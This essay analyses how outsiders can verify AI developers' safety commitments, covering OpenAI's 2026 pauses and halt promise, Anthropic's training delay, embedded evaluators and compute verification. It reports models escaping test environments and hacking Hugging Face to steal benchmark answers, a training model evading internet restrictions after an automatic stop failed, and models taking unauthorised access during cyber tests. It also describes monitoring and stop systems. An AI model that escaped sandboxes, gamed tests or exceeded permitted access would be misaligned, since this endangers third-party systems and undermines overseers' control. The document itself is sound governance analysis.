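The competitor-contingent clause applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

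OpenAI didn't say what counts as rigorous confirmation or who would check it. Its announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers only to a rival that releases a dangerous system. The framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it, which is much harder to confirm because outsiders can't test an unreleased model.

The requirement to stay above the rival protects against a race to the bottom. It doesn't prevent a developer from misjudging its rival and lowering its safeguards, but it limits the reductions that follow. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and developers A and B both have this clause and score 8. A wrongly concludes that B has fallen to 5, so it drops to 6. B correctly observes the 6, but may only drop to a level above 6, say 7. Once A reads B correctly, it has to climb back above 7.

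Rivals can also affect OpenAI's safeguards less conspicuously. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a release's safeguards are good enough, it considers four things, including the risk already present from other companies' models. OpenAI doesn't attach the clause's conditions to this part of the review, so a careless rival could influence an ordinary release decision without any public announcement, and an observer waiting for one would miss it.

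Critics saw the clause as a warning sign. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, rather than safety, governed the company's decisions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Neither addressed the clause's conditions, which are stricter than those in the version of Anthropic's policy that its 2026 rewrite replaced.

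The timing of the revision also looked bad. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that it came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. The same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The head of the Preparedness team had quietly left that role weeks earlier, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, and the new framework appeared shortly after the outlet asked OpenAI for comment. That last coincidence means little, because a 21-page policy takes longer than that to write, and OpenAI said the former team head had been closely involved in preparing it.

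A careful observer in April 2025 could have recorded the framework as "openly revised", with some promises weaker and others stronger. OpenAI had dropped its promise to test for persuasion. It had kept its promise to halt at Critical, but nobody could tell whether it would honour it. OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The promise to halt therefore required nothing of OpenAI yet, and a developer that planned to abandon it later would have left it in too.

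### July 2026: had OpenAI already passed the halt level?

In July 2026, OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model broke out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts thought the breach showed Critical capability, which should have triggered the halt.

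A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, but he conceded that "all severity levels" left room for dispute. The breach may not have involved the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. This objection applies only to the first route. The second fits the breach better, though a critic would still have to show that the attack was novel and the targets were well protected. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models had met the standard, the company said only that it was reviewing the incident and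 would publish a technical report.

Critics also complained about the High threshold, which OpenAI agreed GPT-5.6 had reached. This revived a February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI had argued that it needed protections against a misbehaving model only if High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. In the framework, those words describe the risk, while the list of required safeguards has no such condition. Even if that condition applied, Johnson pointed out, the models in the July breach had clearly worked independently for a long time. OpenAI could still answer that the requirement covers "large-scale internal deployment" and that a test isn't deployment.

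The explanations differed on what was happening inside OpenAI. If it was keeping its promise, it had either stopped work on the unreleased model or had reasons to place it below Critical. If it had abandoned the promise, it was continuing work on a model it knew was Critical. If it was adopting a stricter rule, it was restricting models whether or not they had crossed the threshold. Outsiders couldn't see any of this in July. The right entry was "halt promise possibly triggered; compliance unknown", with a note that OpenAI had declined to say whether the models had crossed the Critical threshold.

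Later disclosures made outright abandonment seem less likely. In August, OpenAI said that immediately after the incident it had paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each workload separately. On 1 September it said another model, Astra, was the first it had designated Critical. This implies that it had never designated the July models Critical, though it doesn't show that the critics were wrong about what those models could do.

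### August 2026: a pause both narrower and wider than the promise

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development and was not involved in the July breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the company's immediate measures, including a pause on any internal Astra work that didn't yet meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

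On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, besides its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, it was keeping its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

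Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but some training and testing of Astra continued during the pause. OpenAI could argue that on 7 August it only suspected that Astra was Critical, or that it had already specified the new controls, so no further halt was required. The second defence is hard to check because OpenAI gave no date for specifying the controls. It wrote on 18 August that it had defined the stronger requirements "over the subsequent weeks" after the July incident.

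In another respect, the pause was wider than Version 2 required. OpenAI didn't have to stop training other models because one had become dangerous, or delay a run that hadn't started. An observer who checked only whether OpenAI had paused would have missed both differences.

The new monitoring also went beyond the old text. OpenAI had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, but it now required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or testing. If the system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

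OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. If those models used half of OpenAI's computing power, for example, monitoring would add about 10% to the company's total. This recurring expense is better evidence than a promise to be careful, although the 20% figure comes from OpenAI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the pause as keeping an old commitment. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, he wrote that OpenAI had "always said" it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and the company was preparing for an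 expected public offering. A developer with no lasting commitment to safety might also have paused to keep its staff or to prepare for the offering.

A shortage of computing power is a less convincing explanation for the August pause. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because demand for Astra had strained its capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). That shortage came after Astra's release, so it doesn't explain the earlier pause. A company trying only to save computing power would also be unlikely to add monitoring that used more of it.

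The competitor clause doesn't seem to have played a part in the pause. OpenAI's two August posts cite its own models' abilities and the July breach, and don't mention any rival's safeguards. Anthropic had said days earlier that it didn't need to pause, so OpenAI was not simply copying its closest competitor. Altman said OpenAI would continue its own safety work while supporting shared standards, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. This is modest evidence that OpenAI's restraint didn't depend on its rivals. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had believed Anthropic was being careless, but Anthropic's argument was that its safeguards already made a pause unnecessary.

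OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, it told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It hadn't promised to do so, but it was late by its own plan. When Astra reached the Critical level, the only published rules for that level were still a halt and a general requirement for safeguards.

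### September 2026: a release, then a second pause

The halt promise faced its hardest test on 1 September, when OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical cyber threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. The release came 27 days after the first public warning.

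The release didn't by itself break the promise, because Version 2 allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and OpenAI says it had strengthened them. A critic could answer that OpenAI wrote the standard while it was working on the model, then decided itself that the model had met it. Version 2 sets out detailed controls only for the High level, so outsiders had no earlier Critical standard to compare with the one OpenAI used. If OpenAI kept its promise, internal records should show that it specified the standard before the Astra work that relied on it went ahead. If it abandoned its promise, they should show that the work continued without a standard, or that OpenAI lowered the standard to fit the release date.

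The next incident was smaller than the July breach but showed more about how well OpenAI followed its new rules. On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to search for information without internet access got around the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The automatic stop failed, and staff shut the run down two and a half hours after receiving an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. If the alert fell under the stricter 30-minute rule that OpenAI had announced in August, staff took five times as long as the rule allowed, and OpenAI was not yet following it reliably a month after adopting it.

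OpenAI's response was nonetheless broader than in August. It stopped the affected run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) also reported. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more attacks on its own system. Training restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* put the halt at 11 days. The wider pause may have been somewhat shorter, since OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the affected run.

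This second pause is the best evidence that OpenAI had replaced its old commitment with a stricter one. No model had crossed a new threshold, so the halt rule in version 2 didn't require the pause. OpenAI paused because its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, relied on the model being unable to reach the internet, which turned out to be false. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it described full safety cases as an aspiration and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

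### November 2026: stricter practice without a new promise

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a stricter system than version 2. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Frontier training takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. OpenAI also said it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

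OpenAI had also built a central stop system called Control Room, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of someone ordering a stop. That wouldn't have helped much in September if staff had still taken as long to give the order. But The Insider reports that the AI monitor can now order a stop itself, and that if Control Room fails, all requests from frontier research models are blocked until it is working again. Both features directly address the September failure, but outsiders will learn whether they work only if OpenAI reports the next incident as openly as it did the last.

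The November document mostly describes what OpenAI does rather than promising what it will do. For example, OpenAI writes that it believes training without live internet access is the responsible approach, but it could change this view without breaking a promise. The document is also looser than version 2 on oversight. In 2025, OpenAI gave the Safety Advisory Group the job of reviewing every release covered by the framework. In November, it wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. This could be casual wording in a blog post or an early sign of a weaker role for the group, so an observer should record it and check the next framework.

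As of early December, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a third version. The promise to halt at the Critical level therefore remains in the 2025 text, alongside newer practices that are stricter in most respects but easier for OpenAI to withdraw. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, says that it and the Preparedness Framework together describe the company's practices, so an observer should check both before deciding that a rule has disappeared.

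### What the record supported by December 2026

The table gives a rough calculation for the promise to halt. The percentages are guesses at how likely each event would have been under each explanation, and the last row is calculated as if all three explanations were equally likely at the start.

| Event | Old rule kept | Rule abandoned when costly | Stricter rule adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows work on Astra and other models in August | 80% | 40% | 80% |
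| It releases Astra 27 days after the first warning | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| It pauses in September, though version 2 didn't require it | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| It has no new version of the framework by December | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| **Probability of the explanation** | **40%** | **13%** | **47%** |

The 13% probability of abandonment depends on the assumption that a developer without a lasting commitment would probably not have paused. But such a developer might have paused anyway after a hack that made headlines, with state attorneys general asking questions and a share sale expected. If its chance of pausing was 80% in August and 40% in September, the probability of abandonment rises to 55%. The calculation also treats the two pauses as independent, but both followed embarrassing incidents and may have had the same cause.

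By December 2026, OpenAI's practices were stricter than in July, if its own account is accurate, and it had twice accepted delays to valuable work. It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt, because the public record doesn't show when it specified the Critical standard or which Astra work went ahead before then. The entry for that promise should read "still in the text; compliance in August 2026 unknown", and the entry for the new practices "stricter, but not yet a published commitment". The C grade that OpenAI got from the Future of Life Institute in the summer doesn't help here, because it rests on evidence from before the breach.

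Dated internal records would be the best evidence for settling the first entry, and the embedded evaluators that OpenAI has promised to admit might be able to see them. The finding should be "kept" if the records showed that OpenAI had specified the standard before the Astra work continued, and "abandoned" if they showed that managers had let the work continue without a standard or had relaxed one to meet the release date, however impressive the later pauses were.

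The next version of the framework will matter most for the second entry. If OpenAI turns its November practices into duties, with a clear rule for when training must stop, that would support the view that it has replaced the old commitment with a stricter one. If it removes the instruction to halt and only describes its current safeguards, the finding for the halt promise would be "openly revised", and the promise would be weaker even if the safeguards were better. It would also help to know what happened to the large training run that OpenAI put on hold in August, and whether the run met OpenAI's conditions. A third pause would be more convincing than the first two if it delayed an important model when no hack was in the news.

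## Confirming a return to restraint that outsiders cannot see

A training run that starts late is nearly invisible to outsiders, unlike a model release, which anyone can see because customers start using the model. During the delay, the company's products stay on sale, its data centres stay busy with other work, and outsiders rarely know when the run was due to begin. To confirm that the developer deliberately held back, an observer has to establish the planned and actual start dates and the reason for the delay, and usually only the developer has records of these.

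Training runs get delayed for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or unfinished data, and a developer wanting credit for caution could describe such a delay as a safety measure. A developer may also hold back for weeks without telling anyone. Anthropic's record for 2026 includes a pause that outsiders learned about afterwards and a delay that the company announced while the delay was still under way.

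### A conditional promise and an unannounced pause

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company's record, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Simple arithmetic supports this view, because if five rivals each had an independent 50% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five would do so would be about 3%.

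The word "verifiably" made the condition even harder to meet. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow progress across the whole frontier. It has 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The missing tools presumably include those for checking on rivals, so in June Anthropic had made its promise depend on a check that nobody could yet do reliably.

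Anthropic acted more cautiously that summer than its public position suggested. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It argued at first that it had no immediate need to pause as long as its safety guardrails were followed. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a month of changes. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It had also suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks that a model practises on) for those models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pause.

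In mid-August, Anthropic was probably pausing some training, as OpenAI was, but the public record showed only OpenAI's pause. If a rival with a competitor-contingent clause had relied on that record, it could have treated Anthropic as less careful than it was.

Reports differ on the scope of the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models, which sounds like a general halt. Axios reported that Anthropic had suspended only the riskier environments, and an evidence log should use this narrower account because it is more specific. Both reported that about 150 product engineers had moved to security and related work. According to Nolan, these moves began in April, so they can't all have been a response to the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July.

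### The evidence for the November delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had raised the security and safety standards it must meet before training, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier.

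| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filing, 26 October | Anthropic had "recently" decided to delay a new base model by more than a month | The original date, and whether the run would have slipped anyway |
| Amodei's essay, 30 November | The original and new months, and the reasons | Everything that depends on Anthropic's word |
| Legal liability for false statements | Anthropic probably didn't invent the delay | Whether it left out other reasons |
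| Staff moves and security repairs | Anthropic used at least some of the time for safeguards | Whether the safeguards are now good enough |

The best of these is the filing, an S-1, which a company submits before selling shares to the public in the United States. The statement appeared among the risk factors, where lawyers usually warn about what "may" happen, but it described a decision Anthropic had already made. A false claim about a past decision is riskier for a company than a vague warning. Anthropic also filed the S-1 before November, so it can't have made up the explanation after missing its start date. It could still have known in October that something else would make the run late.

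Because of the legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. It objects that nobody outside the company saw the planned date or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. On the public evidence, this is correct. The delay also could not have been complete in early December, because even if Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November, less than five of the promised six weeks had passed.

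The same critic makes a weaker argument from timing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, released two more models on 9 November, and listed its shares ten days after that. Tech Trenches concedes that this doesn't prove anyone timed the warnings to help sales. Anthropic had so many launches and financial milestones in 2026 that almost any announcement would have fallen near one. The releases do show that the delay had not yet held up anything Anthropic was selling.

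### How much difference six weeks makes

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026) gives a median of two to three days in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, but thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland compares this with waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

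| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model. The comparison is still useful because it shows that postponing one run has little effect while the developer's other research continues, whereas a waiting period slows each step at which one AI model helps to build the next.

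Research at Anthropic was also speeding up. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a developer that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace. A developer can therefore keep its promise to delay a run and still advance much faster than it did a year earlier.

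The delay could be sincere even if it has little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose customers by starting a run late. Lifland's estimate also leaves out any benefit from better safeguards. If Anthropic used the time to make its model weights harder to steal, that would reduce the risk without changing the arrival date.

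### A stricter practice, but no restored promise

Like the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February, the delay holds back training until safeguards are good enough. But the old commitment was a published rule, though a conditional one, while the delay is a decision about one model. Anthropic hasn't published what would require another delay or what standard will end this one.

The closest thing to a new promise is a remark in Amodei's essay. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as saying that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A change in the company's own beliefs would trigger this promise, so its baseline entry would have to read "no outside observation". In the same sentence, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

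The current policy doesn't fill the gap. It allows Anthropic to pause but requires a delay only in two narrow situations that depend on rivals. thezvi read version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" that Anthropic could change at any time. Steven Adler made a similar point about the summer pauses at both companies, telling Nolan that the changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

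Whether Anthropic is bound by a rule or makes its own decision could soon matter. Version 2.2 required protection against theft by states once AI could roughly double the speed of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk by 15 July. The two thresholds are defined differently, so the finding doesn't prove that the old rule would have applied. But under the old rule, outsiders could at least have asked whether Anthropic had the required security. By contrast, Anthropic itself chose the length of the November delay and the conditions for ending it.

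The delay goes further than the June pledge in one way, since Anthropic delayed the run even though the condition that every rival verifiably slow down had not been met. In the race game's terms, it played Safe without waiting for its rivals. One such action doesn't show that it has adopted Always Safe, and it may well become less cautious if a rival pulls ahead. The finding for the old pause commitment is still "openly revised". The delay needs its own entry, such as "stricter practice, announced; not yet complete or confirmed".

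### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators

An embedded evaluator could see the planning documents that outsiders can't. On 12 September, in the first of his two essays, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators this access too.

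METR has the widest access so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing what they cover.

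Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. If a report from that tier never appears, outsiders can't tell whether the work is unfinished or Anthropic has blocked publication.

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture has more to lose from an unfavourable report than an evaluator with its own funding, though it may still do excellent work.

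On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give them internal resources such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. For example, six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training encourages models to work against their developer, whether models have tried to do so, and whether anyone would notice such attempts. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

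Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This could be a serious limit on questions about dates or a manager's reasons, because staff may know things that nobody wrote down.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House commitment it had signed later in September, which thezvi thinks is plausible, and didn't mention the stronger promise. In a later post on Amodei's second essay, thezvi added that neither company was giving the full employee-like access it had promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

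The criticism fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. An assessor who gets only the material needed for an agreed question is much less likely than an employee to come across a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to the promise. METR isn't allowed to see model architecture, which could make it harder to assess how Anthropic trains its models but shouldn't prevent METR from checking when a training run was due to start.

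Access helps confirm a return to restraint only if someone asks the right question. Apollo's list has no question about when OpenAI specified its safeguards for Critical models. Outsiders need that date to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt in August. To check Anthropic's delay, METR would need to compare the plan as it stood in October with the record of when large training jobs began. It would also need to know what standard Anthropic set for starting the run and whether managers changed that standard.

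### What METR's reviews confirmed and what they could miss

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, neither of which came from the new embedded arrangement. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication but required no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

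Anthropic claimed that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals was low in July, and Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that this was right. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. This is only mildly reassuring about the company's restraint, because the protection from limited abilities will weaken as the models improve.

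The reviewers also thought Anthropic's methods might not reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because they had only the company's own report, the reviewers could find gaps in its reasoning but couldn't check whether its factual claims were true or whether it had left anything out.

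For its second review, published on 5 November, METR had much more access, including scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI-driven research had been low. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says that this work began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it.

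Data on unreleased models made it hard to maintain that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Someone looking only at public models could have argued this, as thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An observer who judged Anthropic's pace from its releases could therefore have missed the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

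Preparing for outside scrutiny can also turn up evidence that the developer had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases of unauthorised access. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the search had overlooked, which revealed a fourth case, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Anthropic's first disclosure was incomplete even though the company was apparently trying to be thorough, so an evaluator should ask for the underlying records as well as the company's summary.

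### Checking a slowdown by several developers

A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do needs a way to check all of them. Using the same evaluator at each company would help. In a pilot between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot showed that four competitors would let one outside group examine the same problem, though it didn't check whether any of them had slowed down.

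Records of computing use could add evidence that depends less on interviews. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 58 days on 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Logs of which jobs used the chips, and when, could show whether such a run had started. Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips and compare the logs with the electricity used.

Inspectors wouldn't have to account for every chip. If they could account for 90% of them, a secret run of the same size on the remaining 5,000 would take about 19 months. But a run one-tenth as large would take only 58 days. Inspectors would also miss any data centre they didn't know about.

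It is harder to establish what the chips are doing. Electricity use shows that they are busy, but they could be training a model, running experiments or serving customers. The developer usually labels the jobs, so inspectors would have to examine a sample of jobs to check the labels. Even proof that no large training run had started wouldn't show that research had slowed, because small experiments can produce better training methods. Lifland favours limits on the computing power used for AI research, which would cover those experiments, but inspectors would then have to distinguish research from the chips' other uses.

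Anthropic's 14-day wait is similarly hard to confirm. Logs could show which jobs used a new model during those two weeks. But work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, so someone would have to decide whether, for example, an experiment on more reliable reasoning was safety research or an attempt to make the next model more capable. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggested an evaluator could make that distinction but named nobody to check the 14 days.

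### Four tests for restoration

A developer that has restored a commitment should be able to show both a published rule and better conduct. The conduct needs to pass four tests.

Anthropic's delay should last at least the promised six weeks, and the practice should continue with later models. In the earlier safety-report example, it took five kept promises to bring suspicion back down after two misses. If Anthropic began pretraining two major models a year, five observations would take two and a half years. The 14-day wait should provide evidence sooner, since it applies to every new frontier model.

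The restraint should require the developer to give up something that a company only pretending to show restraint would have kept. The November delay is hard to judge this way because its effect on sales won't be clear until the next model is late. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, but index funds were due to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

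Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, is better evidence. In a reply to a critic, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that the company had models of this class in February but withheld general release until June, when it had better safeguards. He thought this had probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. thezvi agrees that Anthropic has given up a lot through its choices, but suspects that other considerations left it little choice in several cases. The February date comes from Anthropic, but outsiders could see that the model was not generally available between its announcement in April and its release in June.

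Anthropic therefore began this expensive delay in the same month that it dropped its pause commitment. A rival that read only the policy would have expected less restraint than Anthropic then showed.

Confirmation should come from someone who doesn't depend on the developer, has seen the original plan, and is free to publish what it contained. Suppose an observer thinks a late run is equally likely to be a deliberate safety delay or an ordinary slip. If companies announce 90% of deliberate delays and 30% of ordinary slips as safety measures, an announcement raises the chance that the delay was deliberate to 75%. If an evaluator who has read the plan would confirm 90% of deliberate delays and mistakenly confirm 5% of ordinary slips, its confirmation would then raise the chance from 75% to 98%. The percentages are guesses, but they show why a single sentence from METR about the October schedule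 would be stronger evidence than another essay from Amodei.

A developer that has returned to restraint should hold back even when a rival is gaining on it. Anthropic was in a comfortable position when it announced its delay, having released two new models three weeks earlier and listed its shares 11 days earlier. Amodei argues that Anthropic influences the industry far more when it is at the frontier, which would give it a principled reason to resume early if it fell behind.

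The hardest test would come if a rival released a clearly better model in January while Anthropic's safeguards still fell short of its own standard. If Anthropic kept waiting, and METR confirmed that the standard hadn't changed, that would be strong evidence of a lasting change in strategy. If Anthropic started the run on time because its safeguards were ready, it would have kept its word, but observers would still not know what it would do under pressure.

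## Deciding how to respond when the evidence is uncertain

Conclusive evidence that a developer has kept or dropped a commitment may take years, and observers usually have to decide how to respond before then. Doing nothing is also a decision, and a bad one if the developer has lapsed. How much evidence an observer should require depends on the response it is considering, and on how much harm would come from acting on a lapse that didn't happen or missing one that did.

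### When a suspicion is strong enough to act on

An observer can respond to a lapse that never happened, at a cost F, or fail to respond to a real one, at a cost M. Let p be the probability that the lapse is real. Responding is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Responding is therefore the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

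p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false alarm does three times as much harm as a missed lapse, the threshold for responding is a 75% chance of a lapse, or 3 ÷ (3 + 1). In the earlier safety-report example, the chance of a lapse after two missed reports in a row was 84% if committed developers miss 10% of their reports, and 40% if they miss 30%. The table applies the rule to both probabilities, counting the harm from a missed lapse as 1.

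| Probability of a lapse | Expected cost of responding | Expected cost of doing nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.16 × 3 = 0.48 | 0.84 | Respond |
| 40% | 0.60 × 3 = 1.80 | 0.40 | Do nothing yet |

An observer who can't decide between the two miss rates can average the results, weighted by confidence in each rate. The observer would need to be about 80% sure of the 10% rate for the average to reach 75%.

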